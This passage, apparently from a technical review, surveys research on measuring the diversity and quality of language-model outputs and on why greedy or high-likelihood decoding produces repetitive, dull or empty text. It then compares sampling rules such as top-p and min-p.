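Strings of random words would score very well on most of these measures. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) notes that sets of random sentences can look diverse in both form and content, and recommends against measuring diversity without quality. Davey and colleagues encountered this problem with two of the smallest models they tested, Gemma 3 with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Both appeared unusually diverse in Japanese and Basque, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found incoherent strings of characters.

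Human raters can mistake low quality for low diversity. In pilot tests by Tevet and Berant, raters gave low diversity scores to varied sets of bad answers. Tevet and Berant then asked raters to judge the quality of one answer first, and to ignore quality when rating diversity.

Filtering out bad outputs helps, but how one computes the diversity score afterwards also matters. Suppose two models each answer "Name a country on the Baltic Sea" ten times. The first names ten different countries, three of which are on the Baltic. The second names five Baltic countries twice each.

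| Share of pairs naming different countries | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 45 of 45 | 40 of 45 |
| Correct answers only | 3 of 3 | 40 of 45 |
| Both answers correct, out of all pairs | 3 of 45 | 40 of 45 |

Removing the wrong answers and then averaging still favours the first model, because its three remaining answers all differ. Calculating the fraction of all the original pairs whose answers are both correct and different from each other favours the second model, which a user would prefer. The choice of measure can also change conclusions about training. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, cite a 2025 result by Shypula and colleagues that a fall in raw diversity doesn't necessarily mean less diversity among high-quality responses.

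The filter also has to be chosen carefully. An acceptable answer is usually easy to define for factual questions, but for poems or advice someone has to set a standard. A judge that prefers conventional writing will discard unusual outputs that some readers would like, making the model look less diverse than it is.

### HUSE and MAUVE

Two well-known scores combine quality and diversity by asking how closely a model's texts match human texts as a whole.

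HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation) starts with a mixture of texts, half from people and half from the model. Each text gets two numbers: the average human rating of how typical it seems, and its log probability under the model divided by its length. A simple classifier then uses these numbers to predict which texts came from people. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so a score of 1 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 0 means it is always right.

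If the model writes nonsense, the human ratings separate its texts from human ones. If it writes a few good texts over and over, the ratings don't help, but its own texts have a much higher probability under the model than human texts do, and the classifier can use that. Running the classifier on the ratings alone gives a quality score, HUSE-Q, and the diversity score is

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

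For example, an error rate of 0.45 from ratings alone gives a HUSE-Q of 0.9. If the error rate falls to 0.30 when the classifier also uses the model's probabilities, HUSE is 0.6 and HUSE-D is 0.7. The method is expensive because it needs several human ratings for each text. It also needs these probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

MAUVE does without both. It embeds human and generated texts, sorts the embeddings into clusters, and counts the share of each group in each cluster. This gives two distributions, P for people and Q for the model. Comparing them directly would produce an infinite KL divergence wherever one group has an empty cluster, so MAUVE compares each with a mixture, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. For every λ between 0 and 1, it plots the point

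(exp(−c × KL(Q || R)), exp(−c × KL(P || R)))

where c is a fixed scaling constant. The first coordinate measures precision and the second measures coverage. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and it reaches 1 when the two distributions are identical.

A single MAUVE score doesn't show which kind of failure lowered it, and the score depends on the embedding model and the number of clusters. Researchers usually pool texts from thousands of prompts, so a model with one fixed answer to each prompt could produce a pool nearly as varied as human writing. Mattei and Loureiro described this pooling problem.

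### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

The choice of measure and baseline is central to a recent dispute over whether language models all give the same answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations and used 100 of them to test more than 70 models, 25 of which the paper reports in detail. They sampled 50 answers to each query from each model, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, and used an OpenAI embedding model to compare the answers.

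Jiang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between answers, using randomly paired answers as a baseline, which had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. When a single model answered the same query repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

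Their best-known example was the request "Write a metaphor about time". They plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions and described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

A reanalysis in September 2026 challenged both the example and the baseline. The critics pointed out that a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the variation in the embeddings, and in their replication it captured only 25 to 41 percent. They used a language model to label what each metaphor compared time to, in 2,150 of the original answers from 43 models. A river appeared in 90.2 percent of the answers, a thief in 4.5 percent and weaving in 3.3 percent. There were 144 different comparisons in all, but many of the rare ones came from one model that answered with long lists, and without it the total was 78. The answers therefore show one dominant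 idea with many rare alternatives, rather than two clusters. They are still very concentrated, though time was among the least diverse of the twelve topics that the critics tested.

The objection to the baseline matters more for the general claim. Two answers to unrelated prompts differ in topic and vocabulary, so almost any two relevant answers to the same prompt will be more similar. The critics instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These had a median similarity of 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas, and 0.72 when a clustering method did. An average of 0.8 is therefore much less striking than a baseline of 0.1 makes it look.

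Some of the effect remained. Between 20 and 32 percent of the different-idea pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61.2 percent of same-prompt pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data, even with min-p sampling at a temperature of 2. Same-prompt pairs were thus two to three times as likely to pass the threshold.

The critics raised a similar objection to another of the paper's statistics. Jiang and colleagues had found that the 50 most similar answers to each query came from about eight different models on average. The number would be one if each model gave a distinct kind of answer, and the critics calculated that it would be about 22 of the 25 if the models were completely interchangeable. Nobody knows what the number would be for 25 different people.

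They also showed that an embedding measure can rise without a clear increase in the number of ideas. Telling models that they were poets known for startling imagery raised one measure of how widely the answers spread in embedding space from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Neither side had a human baseline. The critics tried to collect one in a small pilot, but suspected that most submissions came from language models. Davey and colleagues partly solved this with OpenAssistant2, a dataset in which several volunteers had answered the same prompts. They compared about three human answers to each of 390 prompts, in 13 languages, with 50 answers from each of 23 open-weight models. The average similarity was 0.857 for repeated answers from one model, 0.750 for answers from different models, and 0.657 for answers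 from different people.

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, since one person cannot answer the same prompt fifty times afresh. Models were more alike than people in 12 of the 13 languages, all but Basque. Similarity measured by overlapping four-character sequences, without an embedding model, was also higher for repeated answers from one model (0.275) than for human answers (0.133). The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, but cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed this result. These results support the claim that models are more uniform than people, but by a much smaller margin than the comparison with unrelated prompts implied. They cover only open-weight models, and three human answers per prompt give only a rough picture of human variety.

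### Shared meaning, different form

Part of the disagreement comes from reducing two long answers to one similarity score. Qiu and colleagues give an example of two answers that differed in content, length and layout. Their embedding similarity was 0.852, but human raters scored their overall similarity only 2 out of 5.

Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for overall similarity, and then separately for similarity in meaning and form. Both contributed to the overall rating, but meaning counted for more. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning. Matching the individual sentences of the two answers, using the same embedding model, raised this to 0.606. The correlation between embedding similarity and the ratings of form was only 0.140, which was not statistically significant.

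Qiu and colleagues then applied 25 metrics to 18 models, with at least 30 answers from each model to each of 279 prompts. To put the metrics on one scale, they calculated

N = (random distance − distance between models) ÷ (random distance − distance within a model)

where the random distance comes from pairs of answers drawn across all prompts and models. A value of 1 means that two models' answers are as close as repeated answers from one model, and 0 means that they are no closer than random pairs. N was 0.91 for embeddings, 0.34 for BLEU, which measures shared wording, and 0.10 for the stock phrases that close an answer. The models said similar things in different words, and each had its own habits for beginning and ending a reply.

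The value for embeddings is high partly because random pairs mostly answer unrelated prompts, the same weakness that the critics found in the earlier baseline. Qiu and colleagues use N only for ranking and also report the raw distances. The average embedding distance was 0.101 within a model and 0.176 between models, which is about 74 percent larger. The similarities from Davey and colleagues correspond to distances of 0.143 within a model and 0.250 between models, which is about 75 percent larger, although they used a different embedding model and different prompts. In both studies, switching models added much more variety than asking the same model again.

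Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of open-weight models from 2024 to 2026, and applied the metrics after successive stages of post-training. Across the releases, 22 metrics of variation within a model changed significantly, and 17 of them fell, so newer models repeated themselves more. Between models, 21 metrics changed significantly, and 14 showed the models becoming less alike. Embeddings alone would have suggested that the models were becoming more alike, because the average embedding distance between them fell by 10 percent, while the distance based on matching sentences rose by 9.6 percent. Model sizes and designs also changed between releases, so these trends can't be attributed to any single cause.

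## Why does the most probable text come out repetitive and dull?

A language model's most probable text is often one phrase repeated over and over, even though training teaches the model to give human writing a high probability. Holtzman and colleagues showed this in 2019 with GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters. They had it generate 5,000 passages of at most 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web document held out of its training data. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase, of two or more tokens, at least three times in a row. They also scored the human continuations with the same model.

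| Text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | 0.31 |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% | 0.50 |
| Beam search, beam of 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | 0.44 |
| Top-k, k = 40, at T = 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.44 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.39 |
| T = 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.35 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.32 |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.28 |

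A perplexity of 1.50 corresponds to an average token probability of about 0.67, compared with 0.08 for the human text. Beam search looped less than greedy decoding, but largely because wider beams produce shorter passages. In one example, with a beam width of 64 or more, the most probable continuation was to end the text immediately. Plain sampling almost never looped, but its text was often incoherent. Top-p sampling largely avoided both looping and incoherence.

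### The repetition feedback loop

Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that each time a phrase repeats, the model gives the next repetition a higher probability. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop* by training a model about the size of GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia articles, then feeding it sentences repeated up to 100 times. With the sentence "I love oranges", for example, one can compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

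A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90 percent of its tokens, even when the "sentence" was made of random words. Further copies raised the probability almost steadily until it levelled off. It rose faster and ended higher for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding tends to write such sentences, which makes it prone to repetition. People rarely repeat sentences this way, and only 0.02 percent of the sentences in the Wikipedia articles repeated the one before.

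The usual explanation is a copying circuit built around induction heads. Attention heads are the parts of a network that retrieve information from earlier tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes how two kinds of attention head process the sequence A B C A B. One kind marks each token with the token that came before it, so C carries a mark for B. At the final B, the induction head uses that mark to locate C and raises the probability that C comes next. Researchers have worked this out in detail only for small models, and larger ones are more complicated, according to the review.

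Copying earlier words is usually a good way to predict text, because names and technical terms recur. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) counted words in English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. Ordinary training therefore rewards copying, even though people rarely repeat whole sentences.

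However, induction heads may not start the loop. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave open Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences. Under greedy decoding, 82 percent led to repetition. They then placed each repeated sequence twice in a new prompt, so that the model would reproduce the loop by copying. In the copied loops, the model's confidence started low and rose steeply, and a few attention heads accounted for most of the effect. In the natural loops, confidence was high from the first repetition, and many heads each contributed a little. Some of the heads responsible for copying became active in natural loops only after about two repetitions. This suggests that something else starts a natural loop and copying then helps to sustain it.

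A loop is harder to leave when the model is more likely to produce another full copy. The probability of a full copy is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a ten-token sentence, this is 35 percent if each token has a probability of 0.9, 90 percent at 0.99, and 99 percent at 0.999. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, repeated passages up to 200 times in eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. By the end, the odds that the typical token would continue the loop ranged from about 400 to 1 in one Llama model to about 66 million to 1 in a Gemma model.

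Truncation can make it impossible for a model to leave a repetition loop. When a token has a probability of 0.9 or more, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only that token. Chen and Wang found that in 71 to 100 percent of the passages, depending on the model, every token in the last ten repetitions had reached this threshold. Lowering the temperature first makes the threshold easier to reach. At T = 0.7, a token needs an original probability of only about 0.82.

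Models can also get stuck in loops without truncation. When Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for structured output such as tables and lists, 59 of 360 responses looped until they hit the 3,000-token limit under the developer's recommended settings. The number was 53 with truncation off and the temperature still at 0.6, and it fell to 24 at a temperature of 1.

### The likelihood trap

Counting repetition misses other ways text can be bad, so Zhang and colleagues studied human judgments of quality. They chose 100 continuations from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to cover a wide range of log probabilities, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with log probability up to about −58, then fell as the text became more probable.

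Each continuation was 30 tokens long, so a log probability of −58 means a self-perplexity of about 7. One prompt was a news item about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, that ended with "Quarterback Matt Ryan has the". A continuation with a log probability of −74 sensibly went on to discuss another player. One at −14 finished the sentence and then copied the start of the prompt. For a different prompt, a continuation at −229 was a string of garbled names.

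The figure of −58 applies only to this model and this length, and it is rough because the curve comes from averages over groups of five continuations. It also seems to vary by prompt. When Zhang and colleagues used it as a cutoff in a sampler, it removed almost no samples for some prompts, but for others it removed nearly half and kept the worse ones.

### Search failures in translation

Researchers in machine translation had run into a similar problem earlier. A wider beam usually finds more probable translations, but *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found that quality usually peaked and then declined as the beam widened. The best beam size ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian.

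Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the single most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. This is feasible because adding a token always lowers a text's probability, so the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

| Search | BLEU (higher is better) | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
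|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was no text at all. A translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and an empty translation has only one token, the marker that ends the text. Suppose the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.001 at the start, and gives each token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 0.7. The good translation then has a probability of about 0.0008, which is lower than that of the empty one. The problem is worse for longer sentences, and the empty translation was almost always the most probable for source sentences of more than 40 tokens.

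Greedy decoding and beam search did well only because they failed to find the most probable translations. But almost all of the problem with those translations was that they were too short. Stahlberg and Byrne could test this on 48 percent of the sentences. When they made exact search produce a translation as long as the one from beam search, both methods scored 37.0. Length can't explain the poor text in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where every continuation had 30 tokens. The most probable text therefore fails in at least two ways, by stopping too early and by repeating itself.

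### Four explanations

One explanation, which doesn't require any fault in the model, is that the most probable outcome of a distribution can look nothing like its usual outcomes. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and we toss it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so exactly ten tails will come up about 13 percent of the time. Greedy decoding would return 100 heads every time, even with a perfect model of the coin.

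Something similar holds for text. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the continuations above their turning point together held less than 0.5 percent of the model's probability, so a random sample would rarely include one. This explains why the most probable text is unusual, and why it is dull, since it lacks the mild surprises of ordinary text. It doesn't explain why the text is bad, since the most probable translation of a given length was good. Text also differs from independent coin flips, because a person who has just written the same sentence twice is unlikely to write it a third time. A model that had learned this would give long loops a low probability.

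Holtzman and colleagues offered a second explanation, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. People avoid stating the obvious, so human writing rarely stays predictable for many words in a row. They also ruled out poor search as the cause. Human text is much less probable per token than the output of beam search, so a better search would only produce text whose probability is even further from that of human text. They doubted that larger models trained in the same way would solve the problem, because such models predict one word at a time rather than the text as a whole.

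That last step is weaker than it looks, because next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over texts, including one in which a surprising word tends to follow several predictable ones. The habit Grice described makes human text less predictable, but it doesn't necessarily make a model's probabilities wrong. The habit explains dullness better than it explains loops, which have become less common as models have grown.

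A third explanation is that the problem comes from the training data. Vera Zúñiga's *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes the main evidence, a 2023 experiment in which Huayang Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on portions of text sorted by repetitiveness. The more repetitive portions produced more repetitive models, and hiding repeated words from the model's attention during training reduced the effect. For translation, Zhang and colleagues cite 2018 work by Ott and colleagues, who blamed low-quality training examples and avoided the problem by using a much smaller, carefully checked dataset.

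Something besides the training data and the size of the model also seems to affect repetition, however. Vera Zúñiga compared models of similar size trained on the same collection of text. Starting from 96 random pairs of tokens, each model repeatedly chose its most probable next token while seeing only the last two. Pythia, with 160 million parameters, ended up repeating a single token forever from 43 percent of the starting pairs, and GPT-Neo, with 125 million, from 5 percent. The test is artificial, and with a 16-token window the effect disappeared in four of the six models examined, so it can't overturn a controlled training experiment.

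The model may also have learned the wrong probabilities. In a larger and better-tuned translation system, the most probable output was empty for 25.8 percent of sentences, half the rate of the smaller one. *Jam or Cream First?* (2022) changed the training objective and, at some settings, reduced both the failures of beam search and the mismatch between probable and good translations. If typicality were the only cause, neither change should have made much difference.

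These explanations are compatible. I think typicality and Grice's point explain most of the dullness, while learning errors explain the empty translations and the start of many loops, which repetitive data then makes worse.

### Where greedy decoding works

Greedy decoding suits short tasks with one right answer, such as looking up a fact or extracting a date from a document. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and spreads the rest over wrong ones, greedy decoding is always right, while plain sampling is wrong 30 percent of the time. If the most probable answer is wrong, however, greedy decoding is wrong every time. A sentence can have several good translations, but greedy decoding still scored within one point of beam search in Stahlberg and Byrne's translation test.

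Long reasoning is a harder case. A mathematics problem has one right answer, but the model may write thousands of tokens before reaching it, and many next steps are reasonable along the way.

### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

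All of the models looped at low temperatures, and they looped less as the temperature rose. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76 percent of responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37 percent. Models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped 51 percent of the time on the hardest problems and 13 percent on the easiest.

OpenThinker3-1.5B is a distilled model, trained on the written reasoning of a larger model, QwQ-32B. It looped in 30 percent of greedy responses overall, compared with 4 percent for QwQ-32B. If it had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities perfectly, it would loop no more often than QwQ-32B, so the gap is good evidence that learning errors contribute to looping.

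Pipis and colleagues suggest how such errors could produce a loop. Suppose the teacher that generates the training examples takes the right next step 70 percent of the time and goes back to the beginning 30 percent of the time. If a student model can't distinguish the right step from four wrong ones, it will divide the 70 percent equally among them, giving each of the five a probability of 0.14. Going back is now the most probable move, at 0.3, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. With the teacher's probabilities, greedy decoding would have gone straight to the answer.

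Researchers trained a small model on a path-finding puzzle. Under greedy decoding, it mostly moved back and forth between the start and the first junction, and it solved 5.5 percent of the puzzles, compared with 20 percent for picking a path at random. Raising the temperature let the model escape the loop but didn't teach it the right step. In a version where the training examples also explored wrong paths, a temperature of 1 brought accuracy to 72 percent, but the model's answers were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

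The same experiments suggest a way to reconcile the data and learning explanations of the feedback loop. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the model behaved normally at first, but once it had repeated the loop a few times, the probability of repeating it again rose towards 1. A model may be right to predict that text which has already repeated itself many times will keep repeating, because such text usually did in its training data. In that case, the mistake would be the first few repetitions.

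*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models often cycled through the same ideas in different words before repeating themselves word for word, with many sentences beginning "But" or "Wait". Its benchmark, LoopBench, has 700 problems designed to cause loops, including long division and logic puzzles. Open reasoning models looped on 15 to 62 percent of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, leading commercial models of 2025 that have since been replaced by newer ones, looped on about 5 percent with reasoning turned on, and on none of the AIME problems. Some models still repeated strings of digits at a temperature of 1.

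In more ordinary use, loops are now uncommon. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) sampled three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, drawing ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts. At a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, only a few percent of the responses ended in a loop. The rate depends heavily on the type of request. Under recommended settings, Chen and Wang found loops in 21 percent of Qwen3-4B's structured outputs but in none of its responses to prose-writing prompts. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16 percent of its structured outputs and 7 percent of its prose responses.

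Some newer models still get stuck repeating themselves when asked for long factual lists. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked Google's Gemma 4 models for lists such as the 88 constellations, at a temperature of 0.7. The smallest model looped in seven of eight attempts. In one, it got most of the first 47 constellations right and then wrote "Volans" for each of the remaining 41. Changing a small number of the models' internal components cut the loops on new prompts from 46 to 12 out of 384 responses. But when the two largest models were allowed longer responses, many of the remaining failures were of a different kind. The model kept correcting itself about the same uncertain fact for thousands of tokens and never settled on an answer.

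## Can a better sampling rule avoid the trade-off?

Plain sampling avoids most of the loops and dullness of greedy decoding, but the text tends to become incoherent as it gets longer. Temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p all reduce this problem by lowering the chance of picking unlikely tokens, but they also lose some variety. Human ratings suggest that these rules differ less than their reputations imply. Recent theory suggests that a rule can't avoid the trade-off if it relies only on how the model ranks the next tokens.

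### Why plain sampling falls apart

In the earlier example where absurd tokens hold 2 percent of the probability at every step, a 200-token text has less than a 2 percent chance of avoiding all of them. Better models give absurd tokens less probability, but longer texts offset this. If the absurd tokens hold only 0.1 percent, a 1,000-token text still has a 63 percent chance of including at least one.

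An odd token does harm mainly by making further odd tokens more likely, which researchers call error accumulation. Every token the model writes becomes part of the text it has to continue. During training that text always came from people, so the model has had little training in continuing from its own mistakes. After an odd token it is less certain what should follow, and its probability spreads over more tokens, including other odd ones.

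Entropy gives a way to measure the drift. If a model had learned human writing perfectly, its own texts would be statistically indistinguishable from human ones, and its average surprise would be the same on both at every position. Cao and colleagues tested this by giving base models 128 tokens of a human text to continue, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. They used 5,000 examples each of encyclopedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems, and calculated

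calibration error = average entropy per generated token − average log loss per human token

The models' log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from the beginning of the text to the end, but entropy kept rising on text the models generated themselves. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* had reported the same rise in 2019 and proved that even a model close to the true distribution can drift like this, by an amount that may grow with the square root of the number of tokens.

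### Larger models drift nearly as fast

Cao and colleagues measured the error in 19 base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. They fitted a power law to each model family, with error proportional to model size raised to an exponent. A more negative exponent means the error shrinks faster as models grow.

| Text | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
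| Encyclopedia articles | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Cutting the error to a tenth would take a ten-billion-fold increase in scale if the exponent is −0.10, or about a thousandfold increase if it is −0.33.

The predictions come from a simple model of rare tokens. In this model, a program counts how often each token occurs in a text of m tokens, then generates tokens in proportion to those counts. Its output remains normal as long as everything in the context occurred at least twice in that text, but becomes close to random once it generates a token that occurred only once. The rate of derailment therefore depends on the total probability of the tokens that occurred only once.

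In many collections of text, the frequency of the i-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/iᵅ, where α describes how quickly frequencies fall off. The probability of producing a once-seen token is then proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

When α is close to 1, the exponent is close to zero. More text makes some rare words familiar, but it adds new rare words almost as quickly. Cao and colleagues measured an α of about 0.92 for the encyclopedia articles, 1.11 for the stories, and 1.5 for code, where the value is higher because programmers reuse a smaller set of words. When α is 1.5, ten times as much text cuts the derailment rate by more than half.

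The predictions fit the measurements fairly well, but three datasets are too few to establish the relationship. Real models also do much more than count words. Cao and colleagues suggest that ideas are distributed like words, so a larger training set always contains new ideas that appear only once. The newer model families did better on prose than the older ones, perhaps because developers now finish training on cleaner and less varied text. Most of those developers haven't published their training data, so outsiders can't check this.

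The temperature at which entropy matched log loss was also about the same for small and large models. This would explain why people use similar settings for both, even though the larger models write better. But at every size, lowering the temperature to that point raises log loss.

### Calibration at no cost, in theory

Tempering whole texts can bring entropy and log loss together without raising log loss, but it requires a sum over every possible text. Cao and colleagues found an approximation that works one token at a time:

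P′(w) ∝ P(w)^(1 + a) × exp(−a × F(w))

Here F(w) is the entropy of everything the model would go on to write if it chose w, and a sets the strength of the correction. The first factor is an ordinary reduction in temperature, and the second lowers the probability of tokens that lead to unpredictable text. In the earlier tree, this rule, like whole-text tempering, favours A, whose endings are more predictable.

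The correction is also suited to reducing derailment. An absurd token makes the model's predictions of what comes next uncertain, so the token's F(w) is high. An unusual but sensible word may have the same probability and a much lower F(w), so the correction would reduce its probability less.

Cao and colleagues proved that this approach can work if a learning algorithm can predict future entropy accurately on new text. The procedure starts with the last token and works backwards, choosing a value of *a* for each position and training predictors of what follows. The corrected model has entropy close to its log loss, and its log loss is no higher than before.

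Nobody could run this procedure at a realistic scale because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. A 1,000-token text would require tens of millions of predictors, each trained on many sampled continuations. The proof does show that calibration can improve without reducing coverage, but this requires information about what is likely to follow each token, which ordinary sampling rules don't have.

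### Comparing the rules at equal entropy

Any sampling rule can look better than another if it is set to produce less diverse text, so a fair test has to compare rules at the same level of diversity. Zhang and colleagues ran the first large comparison of this kind in 2020. They tested five settings each of temperature, top-k, top-p and selective sampling, which is an approximation of whole-text tempering. For each of the 20 settings, GPT-2 wrote ten 30-token continuations of each of 48 prompts, for a total of 9,600.

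Crowdworkers saw five continuations of the same prompt at a time, each from a different setting, and rated them on a five-point scale. Because workers disagreed about the absolute scores, Zhang and colleagues converted the ratings into over 38,000 comparisons that recorded only which of two continuations a worker had rated higher. Agreement between workers was still low, at 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

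Plain sampling had the highest entropy and the lowest quality. Over a wide range of entropy, temperature, top-k and top-p produced text of about the same quality. They differed only at low entropy, where top-p did best, followed by top-k and then temperature. Selective sampling did worse than all three throughout, although exact whole-text tempering gives the highest average log probability for any given entropy.

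Zhang and colleagues paired continuations from other decoding rules with plain samples that had the same total probability. Raters clearly preferred the continuations generated at a temperature of 0.7 to the plain samples paired with them. A rule that works token by token must therefore do something useful besides raising the probability of the whole text.

The formula for temperature sampling suggests a possible advantage over whole-text tempering. At each step, the formula divides by the sum of P(v)^(1/T), which for T below 1 is smaller when many tokens are plausible. Of two equally probable texts, temperature sampling therefore favours the one whose unlikely words come where many words were plausible, whereas whole-text tempering gives both the same weight. An unlikely word is normal in such places, but it is more likely to be a mistake where one word was almost certain.

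The fixed probability cutoff described earlier also put selective sampling at a disadvantage. The result may not apply to other tasks. In Tomihari and Sato's mathematics tests, where more probable solutions were more often correct, another approximation of whole-text tempering did much better than plain sampling.

### The dispute over min-p

Zhang and colleagues' study predates min-p. Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improved both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures.

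The argument for min-p is that it lets in far fewer unlikely tokens than top-p when the temperature is high, as in the rainbow example. Temperature changes a ratio r between two probabilities to r^(1/T), so min-p with a base value b keeps every token whose original probability was at least b^T times that of the most likely token. With b = 0.1, this threshold is 0.1 at T = 1, 0.01 at T = 2 and 0.001 at T = 3. More tokens pass as the temperature rises, but the number of absurd tokens in the tail doesn't affect the threshold.

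Nguyen and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using Mistral 7B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Temperature | Plain sampling | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.2 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Min-p is far ahead at a temperature of 1.5, but every rule does better at 0.7, where the difference between min-p and top-p is within the margin of error. On GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, min-p scored 24.6 percent at a temperature of 3 and top-p scored 0.5 percent, but guessing would score about 25 percent. At that temperature, min-p seems to have kept the model able to name an option without helping it choose the right one.

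Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that it didn't support the claims. They began with the human ratings, for which participants had read sets of three stories by Llama 3 70B and scored each set from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity. The original paper described a comparison between min-p and top-p. Participants had also rated plain sampling, but the paper left out those scores, which made up a third of the total. Nguyen and colleagues later added them to the table.

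The original paper pooled all the settings and reported a significant advantage for min-p. In half of them, top-p had p = 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding, and its stories scored only about 2 out of 10 for diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues instead analysed the higher-diversity settings, as Nguyen and colleagues had told them to. They ran twelve tests, comparing min-p with two other rules at three temperatures on two ratings. Five tests favoured min-p at the 5 percent significance level. After a correction for running twelve tests, only the quality comparison with plain sampling at a temperature of 3 still did.

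Min-p had the highest average for both ratings at all three temperatures, so it may have a small advantage. At a temperature of 1, its quality score was 8.02, compared with 7.96 for plain sampling and 7.67 for top-p. At a temperature of 3, min-p scored 7.57, plain sampling 6.83 and top-p 7.11. But all the participants read the same three stories for each setting, so a difference could come from those particular stories, and adding participants wouldn't rule this out.

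Nguyen and colleagues ran a second study with full-length stories and more reasonable settings for top-p. It also applied temperature before truncation, the standard order, which the first study had reversed. They say the results reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p was ahead only at settings where it scored lower than it did at others. A user who wanted the best stories would choose one of those other settings, where min-p had no advantage.

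Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a much larger test on GSM8K, with nine models, in both base and post-trained versions, at 31 temperatures. They compared the best score each rule could reach when all the rules had the same number of settings to try. Min-p did no better than the others. When they repeated the test with a different prompt format, min-p was ahead for 2 of 12 models.

However, this test measured only accuracy, which is usually highest at low temperatures, where the rules behave almost identically. It can't show whether min-p allows more variety at the same accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues examined that by plotting accuracy against the variety of correct answers for 20 settings of each rule. Min-p achieved better combinations of the two than top-p, but they used only one 7-billion-parameter model and one set of maths problems.

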